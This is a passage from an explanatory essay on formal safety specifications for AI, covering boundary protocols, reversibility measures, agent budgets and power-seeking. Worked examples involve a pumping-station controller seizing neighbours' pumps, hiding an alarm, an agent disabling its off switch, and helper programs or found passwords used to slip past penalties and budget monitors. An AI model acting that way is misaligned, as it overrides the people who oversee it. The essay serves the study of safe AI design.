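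Dalrymple thinks Critch's full vision of boundary protocols would be strictly better than his own if it worked, but he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics. A usable version would have to define at least who can consent for whom, what a given consent covers, when it expires, and which ways of obtaining it make it void. Contract and medical law have rules for all of these, but courts interpret their wording case by case.

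### Clean air and water

Lakin proposed that clean water, clean air and a "tractably small" set of other requirements would need separate clauses, and Dalrymple agreed. Dirty water crosses a boundary when it enters people's bodies, but a controller that stops pumping water crosses none, so it satisfies every rule against crossing boundaries.

The same gap appears on a larger scale in a comment on Lakin's compilation. Suppose AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machinery. Everyone dies, though the AI never touched anyone. Lakin answers that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would amount to theft. Whether the AI violated a boundary then depends on whether it made a promise, and so on a theory of agreements that boundary protocols were supposed to provide.

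The council could more simply add a separate clause requiring, with a stated probability over a stated period, that every household receives at least 50 litres a day and that contaminants stay below fixed limits. This clause can be written without a Markov blanket and covers most of what the town wants from its water supply. The boundary rule covers the residents' valves and the neighbours' pumps.

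### Moving bodies, clocks and speech

Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, doubted that Markov blankets could represent boundaries at all. Lakin's *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates this doubt with a model whose variables describe small regions of space at particular times. In the model, a grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, chosen before anyone knows which way the grasshopper will hop. A blanket that encloses both landing places therefore includes empty air, while one that encloses neither leaves the grasshopper out after it hops.

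The usual reply is to choose different variables, such as "the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever it is". Demski has since withdrawn his endorsement of the argument. Such variables make the mathematics work, but whoever defines them must already have a way to identify the grasshopper, so the blanket alone can no longer be used to find the agent. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover agents in raw physics, but less of one for Dalrymple, who expects people to help build the world model and thinks they could label the humans in it as a layer of interpretation.

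The dependence on a clock is harder to avoid. Critch's definition advances the whole world one step at a time. The tap example suggests that the length of the step is crucial, although Critch doubts this. The notice scored zero because it appeared in one hour and the resident obeyed in the next. If she reads it and closes the tap within the same hour, the notice is not yet part of P_t when the command is issued. The command then predicts her action directly, and infiltration rises from 0 to 1 bit. Very short steps cause the opposite error. A bullet touches the skin in one microsecond and enters the body in a later one, so it passes through the boundary like any other perception.

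Dalrymple calls the global clock "clearly inadequate" and would replace it with a partial order, which records only which events can influence which others. The notice would then come before the reading, and the reading before the closing of the tap, however long each took. Garrabrant wants to go further and stop assuming a pre-existing time. Dalrymple thinks Garrabrant's approach is better still but even harder to combine with a definition of boundaries.

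Speech is a problem for any version of this property. A rule against all influence on a person's inner state would forbid an AI from answering a question. Critch's measure avoids this by exempting whatever arrives through the passive boundary, but that exempts lies and threats along with honest answers. If the passive boundary includes the mouth, the measure also exempts poison. The decision rule would detect the poison when the victim died, but it wouldn't detect a lie she believed for the rest of her life. A specification would need to limit what may pass through the passive boundary, based on something other than the amount of information.

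### Nozick's side constraints and non-domination

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick pictured each person as surrounded by a moral boundary that others may not cross without consent, and defended a "night-watchman" state that does little more than guard these boundaries. Dalrymple has used "night-watchman" to describe an AI that would give its citizens basic security, and has acknowledged that the term comes from Nozick.

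Nozick insisted that rights are *side constraints* on what one may do, not a goal to promote. An AI with the goal of minimising total boundary violations will kill one innocent person whenever that prevents two murders. An AI under a side constraint will not, but it will also let the two murders happen. Pandemics forced the same choice. A commenter on Lakin's compilation suggested that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been a justified violation. Lakin conceded that such cases might require minimising net violations, which he disliked because it comes close to utilitarianism.

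Dalrymple's night watchman would score an outcome by how its worst-off citizen fares, counting both boundary violations and any shortfall in basic natural resources. This stops many small gains from outweighing one grave wrong. However, once one citizen has suffered the worst possible violation, the score cannot fall any lower, so protecting anyone else does not improve it.

Nozick also devoted a chapter to risk, because almost any action has some chance of crossing somebody's boundary. A boundary rule for the station would therefore have to limit the probability of a crossing, as the harm bound limits the probability of F.

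A further objection comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose modern defenders, such as Philip Pettit, define freedom as *non-domination*. On this view, a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A controller that holds the code to every household's valve but never uses it has the same kind of power, even though its infiltration is zero. A rule against crossing boundaries would leave this power in place, and removing it would require limiting what the controller is able to do.

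### Implementations

No theorem or implementation from 2025 or 2026 appears to guarantee that an AI preserves people's boundaries. The recent technical work describes boundaries, and the two 2025 papers discussed here are not safety specifications. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no Markov blanket with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space, which measures how strongly the inside and outside are separated there. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) defines a Markov process with an explicit boundary for agents that are part of the world they compute in.

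The closest thing to a working tool is a program from Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) that searches for agents in unlabelled data. It groups variables that share information and tests whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket. If the test fails, it repeats the process with fewer groups. Then it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states. Zarncke tried it on simulated agents that were simple state machines in a shared environment.

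The program soon merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted into one agent, and it did the same with separate solar panels that responded to the sun in the same way. It also needed many samples and tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. It might well treat two water districts that draw on the same river and respond to the same drought as a single agent, and then one district taking over the other's pumps would not count as crossing a boundary. Zarncke says that the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data, and that nobody can observe people's internal states in the detail it requires.

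Computer security already protects boundaries in practice. Lakin's compilation includes Mark Miller's work on *object capabilities*, a design in which a program can use a resource only if it has received permission to do so. Lakin compares the ability to observe something to permission to read a file, and the ability to control it to permission to write to one. The station's engineers could give the controller write access to its own pumps, read access to the pressure sensors, and no access to the neighbours' pumps or the residents' valves. This works because pumps and valves accept commands through a few channels that engineers can list. Air, food and every conversation can affect a person, so a comparable list for people would be far longer and would still need a rule for what may pass through each channel.

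## Reversibility and recoverability

A reversibility requirement lets an AI affect anything, provided that someone can put things right afterwards, so it doesn't need a list of the channels through which the AI can affect people. It also protects against mistakes elsewhere in the specification. If the engineers left something out of their definition of harm, people can still repair reversible damage once they notice it.

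The word "reversible" covers three different requirements:

- *reversibility*: some course of action restores the exact state before the act;
- *recoverability*: some course of action leads to an acceptable state, which need not be the old one;
- *preserved options*: the states that were within reach before the act are still within reach.

Suppose that in N the pumping station's controller can also dose the water with minerals for an hour, which leaves a thin, permanent layer of scale inside the pipes. The water stays safe, the flow stays the same and nobody pays more. The station is then in N′, and from there it moves among N′, D′, F′ and S′ with the same probabilities as before. Dosing is irreversible because no action leads from N′ back to N. If the council accepts N′ as normal, the station has nothing to recover from. But the town has lost the option of using a future treatment that works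 only in bare pipes.

Harm can also be reversible in this sense. A burst main that leaves taps dry for six hours harms every household on the street, even if the station is back in N by evening. A ban on irreversible change and a limit on harm therefore can't replace each other.

### Working backwards from the target

In temporal notation, recoverability is A□ E◇ N, with a set of acceptable states in place of N if the council accepts more than one. A verifier can find the states from which some path leads back by starting at the target:

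1. Begin with the set {N}.
2. Add every state in which some action has a positive chance of leading into the set. Repair can lead from D to N, so D joins.
3. Repeat until no more states join. The table gives the controller no action in F or S, and every action in N′ or D′ leads to another primed state, so the procedure ends with {N, D}.

If the council also accepts N′, the procedure ends with {N, D, N′, D′}.

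"Some path" is a weak condition, since a path with one chance in a billion would satisfy it. A probability and a deadline make it stricter. Let v_k(s) be the highest probability with which any policy can bring the station from state s into the target within k hours. Its value is always 1 inside the target. Outside the target, v_0 is 0 and

v_{k+1}(s) = max_a Σ_w P(w | s, a) · v_k(w),

where a ranges over the available actions and w over the possible next states. In D, repair is always the best action, and the values for one, two and three hours are 0.9, 0.9899 and 0.9989. If the council wants a 99% chance of recovery, D narrowly fails with a two-hour deadline and passes with a three-hour one. No deadline brings the value above 0.99989, because a repair can contaminate the water.

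A cost limit works the same way, except that the verifier must also track the money spent. If the budget covers only two repair attempts, the best three-hour plan is to attempt the repair twice and then keep pumping, which succeeds with probability 0.995.

Any policy that keeps the station running could enter F, so the full requirement has to be a harm bound, with the probability of leaving the recoverable set within the time horizon at most ε. With a three-hour deadline and a 99% chance of recovery, a controller that pumps in N and repairs in D leaves the set only by entering F, so its yearly risk is again 0.96%. If only N is acceptable, a single hour of dosing is certain to violate the requirement. Once the verifier has computed the set, a simple monitor can block dosing.

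*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines recovery costs for models that list the possible outcomes of an action without their probabilities. Each outcome has a lowest-cost successful route back, and the *weak* budget is the highest of these costs. The *strong* budget is the highest cost that can arise under a policy that is sure to return. In the paper's example, a shopping agent can always undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1. Getting back to a full cart after placing an order can cost 12, because returning a shipped item costs 10 and the agent must then find the item and add it again. The strong budget for the order is unlimited, since the item may become unavailable again each time the agent tries to add it.

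Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget. The agent would have to ask before attempting a repair at the station even if the repair could never contaminate the water, because repairs can fail any number of times in a row. A successful repair takes only 1.1 attempts on average, but a model without probabilities cannot represent that.

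### Exploring with a way home

Machine learning researchers first needed such guarantees for robots that learn by trial and error. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an exploration policy δ-safe if, when the experimenters recall the robot, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for chance events, the time of the recall and uncertainty about the terrain.

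The definition requires one return policy that works well enough across all the terrains the robot might be in. Suppose one of two bridges is sound, nobody knows which, and crossing the wrong one destroys the robot. A way home certainly exists, but the robot has only an even chance of taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states isn't enough, because the risk depends on how often the robot visits them. Likewise, each of the station's repairs carries an acceptable risk, but over ten years the risks add up to 9%.

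Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that they can check quickly but that rejects some safe policies. They tested it in a simulation of a rover on a real map of Mars, two kilometres by one. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. An explorer with no return condition soon got stuck in one and reduced the uncertainty of the map by 3,214 units. The reduction was 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. Requiring some guarantee of return clearly helped here, although the best result came with a fairly low one.

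*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later achieved similar guarantees with less computation. Guaranteed-safe AI would require more than either method provides. Moldovan and Abbeel average over possible terrains, so a rover may be lost in an unlikely terrain if it does well in the others. A guarantee under Knightian uncertainty has to hold in every model in the set.

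*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a robot with two policies, one that learns the task and another that learns to reset the scene. Before each action, the robot estimates how well the reset policy could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot resets instead. In a small gridworld (a simulated world of squares), raising this threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushes a puck reached its usual performance with half as many manual resets.

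The estimates are learned, so they provide no guarantee. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block off the table.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with a rollback command that restores an earlier state. It reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures in two benchmark environments. Most of the gain came from the rollback command, and part of the estimate did harm when used without it. Physical systems have no such command, and the paper leaves finding a substitute to future work.

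### Penalising lost states

Requiring a guaranteed return to the starting state rules out many useful tasks, such as making an omelette, because the eggs cannot be restored. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, which an agent may accept if the task is worth it. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times d, a measure of the states it has made unreachable.

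Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^n],

where n is the number of steps the policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever reaching y. If s is the current state, b a baseline state and |W| the number of states, *relative reachability* is

d(s; b) = (1/|W|) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

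This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. With the scaled pipes, the controller can eventually reach all eight of the station's states from N but only four from N′, so dosing scores 0.5 when N is the baseline. Contamination scores 0.875 because it leaves seven of the eight states out of reach.

Stopping the pumps also scores 0.875, since the controller has no restart action. The measure counts states without regard to their value, so a shutdown scores the same as a poisoning, and even the lost opportunity to contaminate the water counts as a loss. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This would help, but it brings back much of the work of specifying what people value.

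The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted (*inaction*), and the state that would have resulted if it had skipped only its last action (*stepwise inaction*). They tested discounted relative reachability with these baselines in small gridworlds built to expose the faults of each. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner, and the agent should leave it alone. In Vase, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. In Box, the shortest route to the goal irreversibly pushes a box into a corner.

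| Test | Bad behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish away so that nobody eats it | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Pushes the box into the corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The starting-state baseline penalises every irreversible change, including those that other people make, so it gives the agent a reason to interfere. Under the inaction baseline, an agent that saves the vase is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent can end the penalty by breaking the vase. Stepwise inaction penalises each action only once, but it needs a correction for delayed effects, because a vase that the agent puts on the belt is still intact one step later. Krakovna and colleagues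 correct for this by simulating what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent then did nothing.

An older measure, based only on whether the baseline state is still reachable, failed the Box test with every baseline. Pushing the box in any direction leaves the agent on the other side of it, so the agent cannot return to the exact state by either route and has no reason to take the safer one.

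These tests are better evidence that some designs fail than that any design works. The team chose β for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true goals, which an engineer could not normally measure. In another test, relative reachability with the inaction baseline led the agent to disable its own off switch. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

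Later work used a related measure, attainable utility preservation, which penalises large gains or losses in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this measure and replaces the fixed weight β with one adjusted during operation, which gives formal bounds on the rate of violations.

### Undo for software agents

Since 2025, much of the practical work has concerned agents that use software tools, where actions can often be undone. *POLAR*, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), blocks a tool call unless it can find an adequate sequence of inverse actions using a handwritten table. The team tested it on simulated customer service with six language models in three domains. Average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline domain, four of the six models improved by 0.11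 to 0.18, but in the retail domain one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so POLAR may be more useful than these scores indicate. However, customers often want actions that an agent can't undo, and a strict rule of this kind blocks those too.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes, from those with no effect to those that nobody can undo or compensate for. An action counts as exactly restorable only if the agent has a full record of the previous state, can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Of the 536 tools they classified, 333 have no effect and 115 are irreversible. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, he agreed with the original label for 75 of 148 tools and rated most of the others as harder to undo. Some disagreements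 were about whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery.

Their experiments also show that an undo can do damage. In one test, an agent edits a file, a colleague later edits another paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy. In all four versions of this test, the restore returned the file exactly to its old state and erased the colleague's work. Merging the two edits preserved the work, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge procedure had to stop and leave the decision to a person. Erasing the colleague's work would still satisfy a specification that requires only a return to the old state.

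Sometimes a good repair is the best achievable outcome, so *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) evaluates agents on how thoroughly they repair damage and whether the repair causes new harm.

### Which features have to return

Every act is irreversible if described in enough detail. Running a pump for an hour uses electricity, warms the motor and slightly wears the bearings, and nobody can restore all of that. Specifications of reversibility therefore leave some effects out, even for software. Waghmare and Sufi ignore certain internal logs and timestamps when they check whether a code repository has returned to its old state. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents whose instructions change while they work, excludes the time and computation spent from the agent's state.

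Let h be a function that maps each state of the world to the features that matter. An act is reversible relative to h if some course of action returns h to its old value. If h includes every atom, a specification that requires reversibility forbids everything. If h has the same value everywhere, even a mass poisoning counts as reversible. Choosing an h between these extremes requires a judgement about what matters, and a capable planner will tend to choose plans that damage whatever h omits.

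The choice of features in h matters when people can die. If h includes only the size of the population, a birth after a death restores its original value, so the features have to identify individual people for a death to count as irreversible. Since nobody can bring a person back, the requirement then amounts to a limit on the probability of death, which a harm bound can already express.

Published information is harder to handle because h would have to include what people know. Suppose the controller publishes meter readings that reveal which families are away. Deleting the file restores the server, but anyone who has read it still knows which homes are empty. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even when the agent can delete the message. The danger may still pass, since the readings are of little use to a burglar once the families are home. If recovery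 only requires returning to an acceptable state, the town can recover from this leak, but it would never recover from the publication of everyone's medical records.

If the controller releases carp into the reservoir to eat the weeds, a crew with nets could catch them all on the first day, but not after they have bred. The state becomes unrecoverable without further action, possibly before anyone notices a problem. The deadline for recovery therefore has to allow time to detect the mistake, and the world model has to include breeding.

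Trust depends on history, so if residents learn that the controller hid a contamination alarm, they will still boil their water even if every pump and pipe is back in its old condition. They may trust the station again after years of honest reports, but no action by the controller can guarantee that. By contrast, cooking eggs is irreversible for those particular eggs but fully recoverable if h counts the eggs in the refrigerator and the shop is open.

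The specification also has to state who must be able to restore the features. The controller cannot restart the station from S, but a crew with a key might be able to. If only the controller could return the station to N, the town would depend on it for every recovery, and the formula A□ E◇ N would not show this. A sensible rule would count a recovery path only if people can follow it without the AI's help and someone still practises it.

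*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows how an AI can take options away from one person while helping another. In its gridworlds, an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. The paper measures the bystander's control as the mutual information between the bystander's actions and later states, and compares it with the level under a reference assistant. Depending on the setting, the bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds. Relative reachability would miss this loss when someone else can still bring about the same states. At the station, the neighbouring districts' pumps could still run at every setting after a takeover, but the neighbours could no longer choose the setting.

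### Safety as control of irreversibility

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) treats irreversibility as the central problem of AI safety. Shu and Wei argue that because AI is cheap to copy and deploy, organisations will route more decisions through the most efficient system, and even rare errors will add up. In their view, nobody needs to prove that an AI is always right, as long as no system can cause irreversible harm by itself.

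The formal part multiplies how often a system makes decisions by their average impact and by how widely they take effect. Shu and Wei call the product "decision-energy density". They multiply it again by the share of decisions that take effect without any real chance of outside reversal, which gives the system's "control mass". Whoever has the largest control mass is effectively in charge. They then propose three boundaries:

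- AI systems have no authority over irreversible decisions;
- they have no direct control over critical resources such as weapons, computing clusters and capital accounts;
- they cannot increase their own powers faster than a small fixed rate without outside approval.

Their main theorem states that under these conditions the control mass of every AI system stays below a fixed limit, lower than the control mass of the leading human institution. The proof does not establish this. In their model, a system's decision rate rises at every step in proportion to its computing power, and none of the boundaries stops people from supplying more. If even a small share of its reversible decisions take effect unreviewed, its control mass can pass any limit. The third boundary doesn't prevent this, because anything that grows at even a small constant rate eventually passes every limit. The proof avoids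 the problem by considering only "sovereignty-relevant" areas, a restriction missing from the theorem. It assumes that the AI has almost no authority in those areas, which is close to what it is meant to prove.

Shu and Wei's definition of an irreversible decision, one with a "large expected cost of reversal", is also too vague to verify, because they don't specify how large the cost must be or for whom. A repair at the station usually needs no reversal, but once in 10,000 times it contaminates the water. If that risk makes the repair an irreversible decision, a person has to approve about 96 hours of repair a year. If it doesn't, the controller may carry out any number of repairs without approval.

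Shu and Wei accept that their theorem does not make AI harmless and that their claims need testing in particular industries. They also warn that a person who merely approves a machine's proposals under time pressure has no real control. Their account of how organisations lose control is more persuasive than the theorem. A company automates recommendations, then routine actions, then exceptions, and by the time it wants to undo this, the staff who knew the work have left. But each step was reversible when the company took it, so a ban on irreversible decisions would have allowed them all.

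### Irreversible inaction

Doing nothing can also make recovery impossible. A controller that never repairs faults takes no irreversible action in the ordinary sense, but the station will eventually enter F. A requirement on states, such as A□ E◇ N, covers this case because a policy of waiting must also keep the station within the recoverable set.

A reversibility requirement that covered the whole world would oblige an AI to prevent other people's irreversible acts, including eating sushi. Comparing the AI's effects with what would happen if it did nothing removes that obligation but excuses neglect. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

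Engineers can avoid both results by dividing the features into two groups. The station's controller could be required to keep the pumps, pipes and reserve tank recoverable, whatever threatens them. For everything else in the town, the requirement would cover only changes the controller causes, measured against what would happen after a specified handover to a backup. Someone has to decide in advance which features belong in each group, just as someone has to choose the default when defining harm.

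In some situations every option is irreversible. If a flood threatens the dam, the controller may have to choose between flooding a rare meadow downstream and risking a collapse. No policy then satisfies a strict reversibility requirement, so the choice must depend on a harm bound or a human decision. But asking people takes time. If the controller keeps pumping in D for an hour while it waits for the council's answer, the contamination risk during that hour is 0.001, ten times the risk of the repair it asked about.

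## Limits on resources, footprint and power

A limit on resources can be set without deciding which features of the world have to return to their earlier state. The council can allow its controller £2,000 a month for parts, 50 outgoing messages a day and four pumps, and a clerk could check all three by counting. Such limits protect people only indirectly. They rest on the hope that an AI with little money, computing power and authority can do little damage whatever it tries.

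### Counting what an agent spends

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) argues that every agent needs an explicit budget, using a case from late 2025 as support. An engineering team had deployed four AI agents to do research together, and two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000.

Let c be the amount spent so far and B the budget. The requirement □ (c ≤ B) is a strict safety property, since the record up to the first moment when c exceeds B is a bad prefix. If each action has a known maximum cost u, a monitor can enforce the requirement by allowing the action only when c + u ≤ B. After the controller has spent £1,900 of its £2,000, the monitor blocks a repair that could cost up to £150, even if it would probably cost £80.

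Each resource needs its own counter, and the controller must not be able to exchange one resource for another. If it can buy extra computing time with money left over from the parts budget, the limit on computing time does little to restrict it.

For a call to a language model, u is hard to know before the call ends. Providers bill by the *token*, a fragment of text, and Ye and Tan's monitor gets a call's token count only when the call is over. The monitor can therefore block the next call but can't prevent an overrun in the current one. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

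*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) avoids this by reserving the estimated maximum cost of each call in advance and refusing any call that doesn't fit within the cap. In 160 test sessions with live models, no session exceeded its cap. The default estimate is very cautious and reserves about six times the actual cost on average. It also fails for models that reason at length before they answer, because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the usual limit on output does not cover. This gap is serious because many leading models now work this way.

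Ye and Tan tested budgets on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. One version was limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and the other had six rounds and no token limit. The budget cut average use by 90%, from about 34,600 tokens to 3,500. The share of problems solved fell from 60% to 53%. Ye and Tan report that this fall is not statistically significant, but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size. The limited agents' prompts also included the remaining budget, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the limit from that of the information.

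### Dividing a budget among helpers

An agent that can start other agents can escape a limit that applies to each agent separately. Ten helpers with £2,000 each can spend £20,000. The usual remedy is a *conservation rule*. If an agent with budget B spends c itself and gives its helpers budgets B₁ to Bₖ, then

c + B₁ + … + Bₖ ≤ B

for every resource. The limit on the whole team follows from the bottom up. A helper that has no helpers of its own stays within its budget. If every helper's branch stays within the budget that the helper received, the rule keeps the parent's branch within B, and the same argument applies one level higher. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) contains a proof of this kind for teams of coding agents, with a check of the rule that takes place before the first call to a model. The number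 of copies an agent may start can be one of the resources.

The conservation rule limits what agents receive, so it limits what they spend only if each agent keeps to its share. Ye and Tan report no violations of conservation in 50 trials with a team of three agents, even though one of those trials included the agent that overran its 40,000 tokens.

Programmers can also make mistakes when dividing a budget among helpers. If three helpers read a balance of £100 at the same moment and each spends £80, together they spend £240. Khan's catalogue of 110 budget problems from public software projects, 63 of them confirmed incidents, includes 11 cases of faulty delegation. He searched for such failures, so the catalogue shows that they recur but not how common they are. In his experiment, the carelessly written version overspent in all 30 runs, while three carefully written versions never did. He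 wrote one of these three in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject any code that copies a budget or uses it after giving it away. An ordinary counter with a lock worked equally well, but a programmer has to remember to use the lock.

Even a correct division fails if replies get lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with permission for two payments:

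1. The coordinator gives helpers A and B one payment each, and B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives.
3. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives A's unused payment to B, which spends it.
4. A's original request, which was only slow, now goes through.

A team with permission to make two payments can end up making three, because the coordinator cannot tell a failed request from a slow one, however long it waits. Zhu and Wang's protocol therefore keeps the money charged until the receiving service either confirms the payment or certifies that it never accepted the request and will now refuse it. If neither happens, the system eventually writes the money off. Zhu and Wang also prove that two helpers who cannot communicate cannot both be free to spend the same last unit. Someone has to assign it to one of them in advance, and it may then go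 unused while the other needs it.

Zhu and Wang checked a small model of the protocol, with two units of budget and two actors, in all 16,592 of its reachable states and found no violation. When they restored the refund after a timeout, the model failed within a few steps. A prototype also stayed within its budget in ten test cases, during which Zhu and Wang killed running processes nine times. These tests cover small systems, and the proof assumes that every paid action passes through a gateway that enforces a maximum charge. It does not cover an agent that finds a password and pays by another route.

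### What counters miss

The gateway records only the resources that the agent pays for, so the counters omit pumps that a supplier delivers on credit, computers that a university lends the controller for free, and software that the controller persuades a volunteer to write. Engineers can forbid loans and gifts, but a monitor cannot detect every favour.

An action that uses few resources can also have a large effect. A false contamination alarm sent to the local radio station uses one of the controller's 50 daily messages and may empty every shop of bottled water. The command that takes over a neighbour's pump might cost a fraction of a penny. The council could count each dangerous message as several, but deciding how many would require a model of what each message does and a definition of harm. The budget would then be a limit on total risk, which is a harm bound.

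A budget small enough to rule out damage may also be too small for the job. For example, replacing a burst water main costs far more than sending a radio station a false alarm, so a budget that covers the repair would also cover the false alarm.

### Why a harm bound can favour a takeover

Limiting risk instead of spending does not keep the controller out of the neighbouring districts, because hourly repair meets a yearly bound of 0.1% only if the controller takes those districts over. It can choose to do this without wanting power, because more control over its surroundings makes the required outcome, like many others, more certain.

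Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a formal theory of this tendency. They treat a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state, and define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let μ be a probability distribution over goals and γ a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. V\*(s, R) is the largest discounted total reward that any policy can achieve for goal R from state s. The power of a state is then

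POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, R) − R(s)],

where E is the average over goals drawn from μ. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1. In a state with no way out, the agent gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between two pump settings and keep either forever, its power is the average of the higher of two rewards, which is 2/3. If it also controls a neighbour's two-setting pump, it can choose among four combinations and its power is 4/5.

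Their main results concern *Markov decision processes*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In rough outline, suppose that going left leads to a certain set of possible futures, and that going right leads to an exact copy of that set plus some others. For any goal that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand futures with those of their copies gives a goal that makes right better. Right is therefore better for at least as many goals as left is. Shutdown is a typical left-hand branch, since it leads to one future in which nothing else happens. For agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, a similar theorem compares the sets of final states reachable through each branch, and the larger set is better for most goals.

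### From a tendency to a limit

The theorem applies only to finite environments with the right symmetry and to agents that act optimally. Trained AI systems do not act optimally, and Turner and colleagues mostly leave learned policies to future work. "Most goals" also means most rearrangements of rewards, which need not resemble the goals that training produces. The result supports a general worry about capable planners but does not give the probability that a particular system will seek power.

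An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a counterexample. One action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals, because the more powerful state is a detour for the rest.

The choice of μ is the main difficulty in writing a specification. If every goal in μ rewards being switched off, the switched-off state has the most power. With the evenly distributed rewards used above, a controller that already runs ten two-setting pumps has a power of 1,024/1,025, and an eleventh pump adds less than 0.0005. Seizing one more district would therefore barely change the quantity being limited. The verifier would also have to find the best policy for a large range of goals, which is feasible only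 in small models.

The definition covers how much power the agent has, but not whether it took that power from someone else. A controller gains power whether the council builds it a second reservoir or it seizes the neighbours' pumps, but only the seizure leaves other people with less control. Measuring the neighbours' control directly, as Yang and colleagues did for bystanders, comes closer to what the council wants to protect.

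### A penalty on gains and losses of ability

Turner and other researchers introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty on changes in an agent's abilities, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer chooses some auxiliary goals besides the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let a₀ be doing nothing. The agent maximises

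R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

Suppose the station's auxiliary goals are to run the home pumps and to run the neighbours' pumps, both at full power. If the controller does nothing this hour, it can achieve 0.9 of the first goal and 0.1 of the second. A takeover raises the second to 0.9 and leaves the first unchanged. The changes sum to 0.8 and the divisor is 1, so the penalty is 0.8λ. If the takeover would improve the task reward by 0.05, the penalty deters it only when λ is above 0.0625. AUP therefore penalises gains in power, but the controller will still take over if the improvement in task reward exceeds the penalty.

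The method penalises losses of ability as well as gains, so the agent has less reason to protect any particular capability. In small gridworlds, it produced cautious behaviour even when the auxiliary goals were random. This is probably because an action that greatly affects many unrelated goals also tends to affect what people care about.

An agent might avoid the penalty by starting a second program that seizes the pumps and then ignores the agent's commands. The agent's own ability to run the pumps would not increase, but the neighbours would still lose them. Unlike a conservation rule for budgets, this penalty does not explicitly cover helpers.

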